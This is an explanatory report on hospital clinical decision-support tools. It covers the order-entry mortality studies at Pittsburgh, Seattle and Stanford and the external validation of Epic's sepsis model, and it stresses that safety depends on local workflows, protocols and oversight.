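# Decision-Support Tools in Hospitals: Why Safety Depends on Local Workflows, Protocols and Oversight

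## Decision-support tools, hospital roles and what it means to show that a tool is safe

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, predictions or recommendations about a patient while they are deciding on that patient's care. In hospitals it is usually built into the electronic health record, where staff write notes, order drugs and read test results. These tools can catch a dangerous order or a patient who is getting worse unnoticed. They can also add work and mislead staff. Which of these happens depends a good deal on the hospital's workflows, protocols and oversight.

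The simplest kind of tool is the rule-based alert, such as a warning that appears before an order for penicillin goes through for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. A predictive score estimates how likely something is to happen. In *When Performance is not Enough*, Roller, Budde and colleagues (2022) describe one they built on the records of a kidney-transplant centre. It uses about 300 items from a patient's record to estimate the risk of a serious infection within 90 days. A treatment recommendation names an action, such as an antibiotic and its dose for a patient with pneumonia. A language-model assistant answers questions in ordinary language and drafts or summarises text. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital-medicine division at the Mayo Clinic tried a general-purpose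 assistant for two months. Clinicians first used it mostly for clinical reasoning and administrative tasks, and later more for documentation, summaries and research. They worried mainly about invented facts, unclear sources and privacy.

Experts write the rules behind the penicillin warning, whereas a computer derives a predictive model from past patients' data. In *Bridging the Gap*, a review of research on putting such tools into use, Peek, Capurro and colleagues (2024) write that rules are easy to inspect but miss much of what experienced clinicians know but cannot put into words. They add that models detect subtle patterns but can also reproduce the errors and biases in the data. The American Medical Association reported that 81 percent of physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points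 out that this count includes documentation and scheduling tools.

### One alert, from measurement to treatment

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At four in the morning, a nurse measures her pulse, breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure and types them into the record. A model uses these values and the previous evening's blood tests to score her risk of deteriorating. The score passes the alert threshold, so the software warns staff by sending a message to a phone. A doctor comes, examines her, orders antibiotics and asks for an intensive-care bed.

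Any link in this chain can fail while the model stays the same. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) traces such chains from a weakness in the data to harm. Its main point is that a wrong output may hurt nobody because someone catches it, while a correct one may still do damage. It is a perspective article based on hand-picked literature, and nobody has yet tested its scheme prospectively, but the individual failures do occur.

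On a short-staffed night, the nurse may write the values on paper and type them in at seven, so the model scores the patient on data that are three hours old. Roller and colleagues found that their transplant database contained laboratory values in different units, results from methods that had changed over the years, and fields that staff had stopped filling in. They needed clinical knowledge to work out what the entries meant.

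The usual measure of how well a model scores patients is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model's AUROC depends on which patients it is tested on. The transplant model reached 0.80 in tests on the centre's past records and 0.72 in a later experiment with 120 patients. Performance can also change over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration whose false alarms increased over the years.

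The threshold then determines whether a score triggers a warning. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition, and it falls where the condition is rarer even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Roller and colleagues tried their model at three thresholds. At the lowest, it caught 75 percent of the infections, with a specificity of 72 percent, and 26 percent of its warnings were correct. At the highest, it caught 33 percent, specificity rose to 94 percent, and 42 percent of warnings were correct. Which threshold is better depends on who is available to respond. A ward with a doctor to spare may prefer the lowest, but a single doctor covering four wards overnight cannot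 check nearly three false alarms for every true one. Staff who get too many false or unhelpful alerts start to pay less attention to all of them, which is known as alert fatigue.

Somebody then has to receive the alert, and whether they can act on it depends on the hospital's workflow, meaning the order in which staff do their tasks and who passes what to whom. If the phone belongs to a surgeon who is operating until six, the alert has no effect even if it arrives on time. If it belongs to a nurse who isn't allowed to order antibiotics, the nurse has to find someone who is. Some hospitals have a colleague filter the alerts before they reach doctors, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that this can spare the doctors while moving the work to somebody else.

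A doctor may dismiss a true warning, or she may make the error called automation bias and follow a false one against her own better judgement. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect. Good advice does not always help either. Roller and colleagues asked eight physicians to estimate infection risk with and without their model. The physicians' AUROC was 0.63 without it and 0.62 with it, although the model alone did better than both. Junior doctors improved (0.58 to 0.64) and senior doctors got worse (0.68 to 0.61), but with only four doctors in each group, this may be due to chance.

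Language-model assistants raise a similar problem. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician review of 1,469 encounters in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, in which an assistant had commented on the clinician's notes. The reviewers judged some of its advice actively harmful in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the advice fully removed a risk in the clinician's first draft. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of encounters. Both the harm and the benefit therefore depended on what clinicians did with the advice. A later trial with 9,691 patients, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin also report, found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

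Finally, treatment depends on the hospital's protocols and capacity. Most hospitals have local protocols, their own written rules for handling a condition or task, often adapted from a national guideline. A protocol may require a blood culture before the first antibiotic dose, or restrict a drug that another hospital gives freely. The intensive-care unit may also be full. If the model's threshold flags more patients than the hospital can treat, everyone waits longer, including the patients the model ranked correctly.

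### The hospital as a sociotechnical system

The woman's alert is part of what researchers call a sociotechnical system, in which people, routines, rules and technology together produce the result. It therefore makes little sense to judge one part alone. According to *Evaluation of an Access-Risk-Knowledge (ARK) Platform for Governance of Risk and Change*, Trist and colleagues at the Tavistock Institute in London coined the term in the 1950s. Sittig and Singh's *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology* (2010) divides such a system in health care into eight dimensions.

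On the surgical ward, hardware and software include the network that carries the message. Clinical content is the numbers, text and images in the record. The human–computer interface is whatever staff see and touch, such as a warning hidden behind another window. People means everyone from the developer to the night nurse. Workflow and communication cover the route from the phone to the bedside. Internal organisational features are the hospital's policies, procedures and culture, while external rules and regulations limit all the others. Measurement and monitoring cover whether anyone counts unanswered alerts.

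Sittig and Singh insist that the dimensions depend on one another and do not form a sequence. For example, a change in night staffing can delay the data, which makes the score out of date and leads staff to conclude that the model is bad. Someone who examines only the model will find nothing wrong with it.

This approach changes what counts as an error. In *Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*, Singh, Ash and Sittig (2013) argue that errors should be defined by the user's experience, so a doctor clicking the wrong drug in a crowded menu counts as an error even if the software worked as its makers intended. They planned self-assessment guides for nine risky areas of the electronic record, including decision support, with questions under each of the eight headings. Because the headings do not rank the risks, the team planned to ask experts which items were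 essential for every organisation. The project did not include full validation of the guides.

UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA* (2024) lists the advice Sittig and Singh later gave hospitals about AI: test tools under real conditions on site, set up a committee of people from several disciplines, train clinicians, tell patients when AI plays a part in their care, keep an inventory of AI systems, and have a procedure for switching each one off. The recommendations are sensible, but they draw on expert opinion, the literature and experience with earlier health software rather than on a trial.

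### Who has a say

No single person in a hospital sees the whole chain. The last column below is inferred from the work each group does, not from a count of who caught which failure.

| Group | What they know | What they can block | Failure they are placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Which decision a score could change, and what a good colleague would do without it | Use at the bedside; senior physicians can also stop a purchase | Advice that is clinically wrong, or too late to matter |
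| Nurses | When staff really take and enter measurements, and whom they can reach at night | The first response, by leaving alerts unanswered | Stale data, alerts to the wrong person, workarounds |
| Managers | Staffing, beds, budget, competing projects | Money, staff time, the go-ahead | More follow-up work than the wards can absorb |
| IT and procurement staff | How systems exchange data, and what the contract obliges the vendor to do | The purchase, and the connection to the record | Broken data feeds, changes after a software update |
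| Privacy officers | Which patient data the hospital may use, and for what purpose | Data transfers to a vendor, including data for tests | Data use that goes beyond the agreed purpose |
| Patients | What happened to them before and after the alert, and which risks they accept | Their cooperation and, where the law gives them the choice, use of their data | Harm or unequal treatment that never reaches the record |

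A privacy officer oversees the lawful use of patient data. The comparable statutory role in European law is the data protection officer. The privacy officer's veto matters for safety because a hospital cannot test a tool on its own patients without using their data.

Senior and middle managers have different roles in introducing a tool. *A comprehensive overview of barriers and strategies for AI implementation in healthcare* (Nair, Svedberg and colleagues, 2024) draws on 38 published cases and 69 interviews. According to the paper, senior leaders set a common vision and can order regular follow-up meetings, while middle managers have great influence over what happens on a ward and may be the first people worried staff go to. In the interviews, some clinicians resisted because they feared for their standing or professional identity, and others because they feared patients would get unequal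 care if only some colleagues used the tool. A refusal to use a tool is therefore worth investigating, but it is not by itself evidence that the tool is unsafe.

Researchers have consulted these groups very unevenly. Peek and colleagues cite a synthesis of 111 studies in which health professionals supplied 70 percent of the findings, patients, carers and the public 11.4 percent, and managers and leaders 7.5 percent. Even clinicians were consulted mostly at later stages in 19 of 24 design studies, according to a review cited in *Moving beyond Technical Issues to Stakeholder Involvement* (Kaye, Shah and colleagues, 2024). Kaye and colleagues want patients treated as members of the team but warn against asking everybody about everything. The people consulted should have the knowledge to answer the question, or be able to acquire it, and the burden on them should be proportionate.

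### What the CAIDX interviews found

*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how these groups work together. It comes from CAIDX (Clinical AI-based Diagnostics), an EU-funded network around the Baltic Sea, and draws on interviews with 55 people, including clinicians, managers, developers, vendors, lawyers and IT staff. The interviews took place between November 2023 and April 2024 in Aalborg and Aarhus in Denmark, Lund in Sweden, Rostock in Germany and Wrocław in Poland. The formal analysis covered only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, which one researcher coded. Partners at the other sites then checked the results against notes from their own interviews and discussions.

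The central finding is that hospitals treat physicians' time as scarce and protect it, which sometimes keeps physicians out of the early stages of development and purchase. Yet the interviewees blamed too little clinical involvement for products that did not meet everyday needs. Inviting physicians does not fully solve the problem. One company's managing director complained that the head physician or a researcher tends to come, when he also wanted to talk to people who would use the product every day, such as emergency room staff.

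There were also tensions between professions. Clinicians wanted stable tools that fit their routines, whereas IT staff and vendors were used to constant updates. A hospital's chief information officer said that physicians in particular skipped the training such systems need. Legal, IT security and data protection units had great influence over a project, but often nobody was clearly responsible for all of it. Hospitals also interpreted the same European data protection law differently, so one introduced an application that another refused. People who had spent months on a tool that never reached routine use were less keen to try again.

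A radiologist told the interviewers, "I assume that every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked". Goerss and colleagues argue that current certification suits AI poorly and leaves much of the quality control to users, many of whom do not know they are responsible for it. They call this a dangerous gap in responsibility. They recommend clearly assigned duties and "early and ongoing input from clinical users", and report good experience with central innovation offices in Danish and Swedish hospitals.

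The study recruited participants by word of mouth within the partners' networks, and Goerss and colleagues concede that AI enthusiasts may be over-represented. It included few nurses, who are most likely to know about the values recorded on paper at four in the morning. The study provides good evidence of how implementation goes wrong but weaker evidence of how to fix it, because it did not compare patient outcomes between projects that involved staff early and projects that did not.

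### Showing that a tool is safe

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use and setting. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* distinguishes two approaches. The first specifies properties that the AI function should have, such as robustness, and demonstrates that it has them. The second starts from the system's hazards and derives requirements from them. A hazard is any condition that could lead to patient harm, such as a missed alert or an order that a doctor cannot enter. The first approach is useful, but it does not fully cover how clinicians interact with the AI's output. Evidence from either approach can support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

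The definition includes the setting because the argument for safety depends on it. A hospital might show that its deterioration alert is safe partly on the premise that a nurse with authority to call the intensive-care team sees every message within ten minutes. If a second hospital buys the same software but has no such nurse at night, the premise is false there and the conclusion no longer follows, however good the first hospital's evidence was. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore decline to give universal limits for acceptable errors or delays. The limits depend on the intended use, the patients' baseline risk, the alternatives, the staffing and what the hospital can do for the patients the tool flags.

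A second hospital can reuse a list of known hazards and some technical tests, but it must also validate the tool on its own patients and data before relying on it. One way is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live data but the staff treating the patients do not see its output. This tests the data and the score, but it reveals little about the recipient, the decision or the treatment, because the staff cannot act on output they do not see. For those links, the hospital needs to know whether its human oversight is real, meaning that a person can understand, question and override the output and has enough time to do so.

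Early stakeholder involvement means giving the people who will use, manage, approve or be affected by a tool a say while its purpose and design can still change. The claim is that this makes the tool safer and its safety easier to show. The reasoning is plausible. The night nurse can tell a developer about the late data before anyone builds a model that needs them on time, and a privacy officer who joins at the start can help arrange a lawful test instead of stopping one halfway. The safety argument can also address the specific hazards that staff name.

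There are also reasons to doubt that consulting staff early makes a tool safer. Staff may ask for a tool that is comfortable to use but misses more patients. The people who attend the meetings may not be the ones who answer the phone. A hospital that consults its staff early may also be better run in other ways, so a good result afterwards is little proof that the consulting helped. Sebin and Karaman Sebin find only limited evidence that governance processes of any kind reduce harm to patients. A project can also gather a great deal of agreement and documentation around a tool that does patients no good.

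## One order-entry system in two children's hospitals

In the 2000s, several American children's hospitals introduced Cerner's software for ordering drugs and tests. The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh began using it in 2002, Seattle Children's Hospital in 2003 and Stanford's children's hospital in 2007, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013). Deaths then rose in Pittsburgh among children transferred from other hospitals, while mortality did not rise in Seattle and fell at Stanford.

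With computerised physician order entry (CPOE), a doctor enters the drug and dose at a computer instead of writing them by hand, and nurses, pharmacists and laboratories can see the order at once. Sutcliffe, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, reviewed 20 studies of electronic prescribing for children. They explain that people expected it to prevent errors because typed orders are legible and complete, and because decision support reaches doctors while they are prescribing. Children need such support more than most patients, since the right dose depends on age and weight. The systems in the review offered dose calculators, warnings about dangerous orders, and order sets, which let a doctor select a complete ready-made order with one click. These systems predate machine-learning tools, so differences in the accuracy of predictive models do not explain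 the hospitals' different results.

### Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh hospital bought its system after a 1999 report on medical errors by the Institute of Medicine and a campaign by the Leapfrog Group, which promotes hospital safety. The hospital wanted to be one of the first children's hospitals in the country to put every order through the computer, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006). Another study from the hospital found that harm from drugs decreased after the change.

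Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, expected deaths to decrease too. They looked back at 1,942 children whom other hospitals had sent to Pittsburgh for specialised care during the 13 months before the system was introduced and the five months after. The death rate rose from 2.80 percent (39 of 1,394 children) to 6.57 percent (36 of 548). At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died.

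Sicker children could have produced such a rise, so Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors that predict death, such as shock and coma. The adjusted odds ratio was 3.28, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.94 to 5.55. This ratio compares the odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) after the change with the odds before it. The raw figures give a ratio of about 2.4, so the adjustment made the gap larger. Differences in how ill the children were, at least as far as the records captured them, do not explain the extra deaths.

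The software came with changes to nearly every step between a doctor deciding on a drug and a child receiving it. The whole hospital switched over in six days, after about three months of preparation. Previously, doctors could write orders while a child was on the way, so that drugs were ready on arrival. The new system accepted orders only for registered patients, and staff could not register a child before arrival.

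Entering an order then took longer. In an interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Joseph Carcillo, an intensive-care physician and one of the study's main authors, said that a handwritten order took seconds, whereas ordering for a child coming into intensive care might take 10 to 20 clicks. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, doctors spent several minutes on each order. The hospital also lacked working order sets, which would have saved some of this time.

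After the doctor finished the order, a nurse had to activate it, and the pharmacy had to review and process it. Before the change, Carcillo said, a nurse could go to a dispensing cabinet near the bed and prepare a drug right away. Now staff could get the drug only after the order had gone through the computer. The hospital had also moved dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one. If the child got worse in the meantime, the doctor might be unable to add another drug, because the system locked the record while the pharmacist was using it.

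Doctors and nurses therefore spent more time at computers and less at the bedside, and were further apart while doctors entered orders. The Hospitalist adds that the screens sometimes seemed to freeze. An extra check by a pharmacist is worth a short wait for a stable patient, but a child in shock may not have that time. A count of adverse drug events does not include a correct drug that arrives too late, which may explain why the hospital recorded less harm from drugs but more deaths.

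### Seattle

Before Seattle introduced the same system, leaders from both hospitals reviewed what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh paper was published in December 2005, about two years after Seattle went live, so Seattle must have learned of the problems from colleagues. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006) report in *Computerized provider order entry implementation* that the leaders chose standardised order sets and other ways to make order entry faster. They also kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and stressed that doctors and nurses still had to talk face to face.

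These measures closely match the delays in Pittsburgh. The emergency route is the most interesting because Carcillo had thought it unrealistic. He said that if doctors asked for one, the hospital would answer that it might as well not have the system. A hospital that wants every order in the computer has a reason to refuse exceptions, but Seattle allowed one and still introduced order entry.

The Seattle study covered 2,533 admissions to a 20-bed intensive-care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after the change. Del Beccaro and colleagues found slightly lower mortality afterwards, both overall and among the 284 children transferred from other hospitals, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ratio of observed deaths to those predicted by a standard severity score fell from 0.98 to 0.77 for all patients and from 1.10 to 0.70 for transferred children, but these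 changes were not significant either. The mortality percentages for transferred children are consistent with 12 deaths among 125 before the change and 10 among 159 after, so a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the comparison considerably.

Keene, Ashton and colleagues (2007) made another comparison in *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system*, studying newborns and children who went directly to intensive care at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. They calculated that their study had an 82 percent chance of detecting the kind of increase in mortality they were looking for, and they found none.

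| Study | Patients | Mortality before | Mortality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Pittsburgh, transferred children | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Del Beccaro and colleagues | Seattle, all intensive-care patients | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Del Beccaro and colleagues | Seattle, transferred children in intensive care | 9.6% | 6.29% |
| Keene and colleagues | Montefiore, newborn and child intensive care | 3.16% | 2.41% |

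### Stanford

Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford started its project in January 2006, a month after the Pittsburgh paper came out. Christopher Longhurst, who headed clinical informatics there, told Healthcare Innovation that the hospital customised the software heavily and learned from the children's hospitals that had gone first. It also gave its board a dashboard of 32 indicators for the project, including mortality because of what had happened in Pittsburgh. The hospitals continued to cooperate afterwards. In Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE*, he describes meetings every six months where his hospital and 15 other children's hospitals on the same system shared order sets and both good and bad outcomes.

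His team reviewed nearly 100,000 discharges from 2001 to 2009 and compared deaths with the number expected from 42 similar hospitals. Mortality was 20 percent lower after the change, which Stanford Medicine (2010) equates to 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome of critically ill adult patients* reports a confidence interval of 0.8 to 40 percent, so the true reduction could have been close to zero.

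Longhurst called the result a correlation. During the same years, the hospital also changed its intensive-care staffing, started a training programme for new nurses and set up rapid response teams, which go to patients who are deteriorating on ordinary wards. Any of these could have saved lives without new software. Longhurst guessed that speed mattered. Urgent drugs reached patients 20 percent faster, while harm from drugs, already rare at the hospital, did not change significantly. His guess also fits Pittsburgh, where treatment seems to have become slower.

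### Did order entry cause the deaths in Pittsburgh?

Han and colleagues said that their design did not allow conclusions about cause and effect. When a study compares two periods, other changes between them can also affect the result. Season was one possible factor, because the five months after the change fell mostly in winter. However, mortality in those months was also higher than in the same five months of the previous year.

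The follow-up was also short. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients in an academic emergency department* objects to the unequal periods and to judging the system after only five months, while staff were still getting used to it. Unequal periods do not by themselves bias a comparison of rates. The objection about staff adjustment is stronger, and Longhurst says that the whole increase in Pittsburgh fell in the first three months. But this shows only that the danger may have been temporary. If children died because staff were still learning the system, the way the hospital introduced it was unsafe, even if the system worked well a year later.

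The most important objection is that "order entry" here covers more than software. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists five changes that happened together: the software itself, the ban on orders before a patient's arrival, the central pharmacy, the distance between nurses and doctors, and new roles for staff. The mortality study cannot separate their effects. This is a strong objection to the conclusion that the software kills children, but a much weaker defence of what the hospital did, since the children were exposed to all five changes at once.

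The Seattle study does not settle the matter. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) asked seven experts from the United States and Europe to comment on the two studies. They concluded that the studies do not contradict each other because they are "almost non-comparable" in design and implementation. For example, the Pittsburgh study included transferred children anywhere in the hospital, while the Seattle study included only those in intensive care. Before either hospital made any changes, transferred children in the Seattle study were more than three times as likely to die as those in the Pittsburgh study.

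The experts are right that the difference between the two results does not measure the effect of good preparation. Still, the later studies count against Carcillo's doubt that such systems could work at all for patients who need many drugs quickly. Seattle and Montefiore used order entry in intensive care without a detectable rise in deaths. The adjusted odds ratio at Montefiore was 0.71, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.57, which does not overlap with the one from Pittsburgh. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although different patients, software and preparation could all have contributed.

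Better evidence might come from Pittsburgh itself. According to Healthcare Innovation, James Levin and his colleagues there looked for the causes of the increase in mortality and reversed it. If mortality fell because they changed the workflow while keeping the software, comparing the hospital before and after that change would be more direct than comparing two hospitals. But the article gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

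### Problems that successful hospitals had too

*Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality"* (Sittig, Ash and colleagues, 2006) praised Han and colleagues for publishing such a result and warned that other hospitals had the same kinds of problems. Members of the same group had been collecting examples of these problems. *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Campbell, Sittig and colleagues, 2006) began with examples from an expert panel, added more from five places where order entry counted as a success, and sorted them into types using written cards. The wider project analysed 380 examples and described nine major types, including disrupted workflow and extra work for clinicians (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, *Exploring the unintended consequences of computerized physician order entry*). *The unintended consequences of computerized provider order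 entry* (Ash, Sittig and Dykstra, 2008) found such problems to be common in many different hospitals.

This research makes the Pittsburgh doctors' complaints more believable but less useful as an explanation of the deaths. If successful hospitals also had extra clicks and disrupted routines, these problems alone do not usually lead to a visible rise in mortality. Pittsburgh may have had more of them at once, or they may have affected the patients most vulnerable to delays. We cannot determine which from a collection of examples, because it does not measure how often each problem harms a patient.

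### What the comparison says about involving staff

Del Beccaro and colleagues called the active involvement of intensive-care staff in designing, building and introducing the system a prerequisite for success. In Pittsburgh, Carcillo, a senior physician in the unit that received the sickest children, recalled, "I thought we would just go to the screen and type in the order". He apparently did not know how the system worked until he had to use it. An hour spent with a test version and an imaginary patient might have revealed the problem. However, this is one doctor's recollection, and it does not show whom else the hospital had consulted.

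Sutcliffe and colleagues looked for a wider pattern across 20 studies. Nine described involving staff or other stakeholders in development, but none of the three studies that suggested harm did so. This is weak evidence. If three of the 20 studies were picked at random, there would be about a one in seven chance that none of them described any involvement. One of the three was also a simulation of whether nurses noticed wrongly programmed infusion pumps, not a study of how well a hospital introduced order entry. And a paper that does not mention consultation is poor evidence that nobody was consulted, as Sutcliffe and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss missing descriptions in general.

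Their classification of the software also raises doubts. They list the Pittsburgh system as unmodified in Han's study but as customised in the other Pittsburgh study, which found less harm from drugs. If published descriptions of one hospital's software can lead to opposite labels, they are an unreliable basis for deciding which hospitals listened to their staff.

The hospitals' preparation also differed in several ways at once. Montefiore prepared for about two years, compared with three months in Pittsburgh. Seattle had advice from its own staff, but it also had order sets, an emergency route for drugs and another hospital's bad experience to learn from. Another hospital could copy the emergency route without consulting its nurses, and Seattle's staff might have missed the problem with early orders if they had not heard about it from Pittsburgh. The two hospitals therefore give good reason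 to rehearse the most urgent cases before going live, and to ask earlier adopters what went wrong. We cannot tell from them how much involving staff early adds to that. Controlled studies of tools designed with staff came only later, with early-warning systems.

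## One sepsis model in many hospitals

The order-entry studies compared hospitals that differed in their patients, their preparation and the way researchers counted deaths. Researchers could hold more of these factors constant when they studied the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis. Epic Systems supplies the model as part of its electronic health record, which is widely used in American hospitals. Several teams have tested the model on their own patients. One study used the same definition of sepsis and the same statistics in four health systems, and the results still differed widely.

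### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection gets out of control and damages its organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment matters, but Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who worked on several of the studies below, says doctors can be certain of sepsis only "after the fact".

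To test a model on thousands of past patients, researchers need a rule that a computer can apply to the patients' records to identify sepsis. Three rules are common in the United States. Sepsis-3, the usual one in research, requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection, which researchers infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1, the basis for federal reporting on hospital quality, combines general signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

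*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran the second version of Epic's model as a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. The study applied all three sepsis definitions to the same 198,494 encounters, each an emergency visit or hospital stay.

| Rule | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | Model's AUROC |
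|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The model ranked patients best under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but its warnings were most often correct under the Sepsis-3 definition, with a positive predictive value of 11.4 percent compared with 6.8 percent under SEP-1. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions can therefore report different accuracy for the same scores and both be correct.

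Singh also disputes how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. For the first version of its model, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases. He says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that its definition is not the one that matters to patients.

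### The first version's record

Epic released this version of its sepsis model in 2018. It produced a score from 0 to 100, and Epic suggested alerting staff at a threshold between 5 and 8. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 (7 percent) of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18 percent of hospitalisations but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

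Some of those patients were already receiving treatment. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which the Michigan team considered a small benefit. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic cited the same number in the model's defence, because clinicians might otherwise have missed these patients. Both sides have a point, but the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 38 for each of the 183 patients.

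Epic also called the threshold of 6 hypothetical and said it would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. However, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan used 6 for its real alerts. The hospital's operations committee had chosen it from within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the cases the model missed at 6.

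Kamran and colleagues also measured how much the time of onset matters, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also left out scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the criteria. A model can therefore look accurate because its score rises after a doctor has acted, when a warning is of little use.

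The model's performance also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked US hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, perhaps because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very ill patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, and the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals where 12 percent of patients had sepsis, but performance did not always fall as the sepsis rate rose. A hospital with a rate of 8.2 percent reached 0.70, while one with 6.5 percent reached only 0.60. The researchers thought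 the model might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, but those hospitals may also have fewer sepsis cases to catch.

### When the patients changed

A model can also behave differently in the same hospital when the patients change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version before and during the first wave of COVID-19. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

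Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This could explain the higher share of patients with alerts, but having fewer healthy patients does not by itself increase the total number of alerts, so the new patients must have triggered more. The study did not measure accuracy, so some additional alerts may have been correct. Even so, many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and that response may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

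Researchers call this kind of change dataset shift, in which the patients or data no longer resemble those the developers used to build the model. In Michigan, nurses were the first to notice the effect. They reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital could not have foreseen this from a validation done the previous year. It needed someone to monitor the number of alerts and someone with the authority to switch them off.

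### What the meta-analysis adds

Patel and colleagues combined the published tests of Epic's prediction tools. They calculated an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), below the range Epic had reported. But Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, averaged 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported.

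The sepsis average comes from only three studies. Nine of its 11 results are from the nine-hospital comparison. The other two are from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so the analysis probably counts some patients twice. The variation between sites is more informative than the average. Even the two Michigan studies, which used the same threshold and found nearly the same AUROC, reported PPVs of 12 and 8 percent. They defined sepsis differently, and its frequency also differed.

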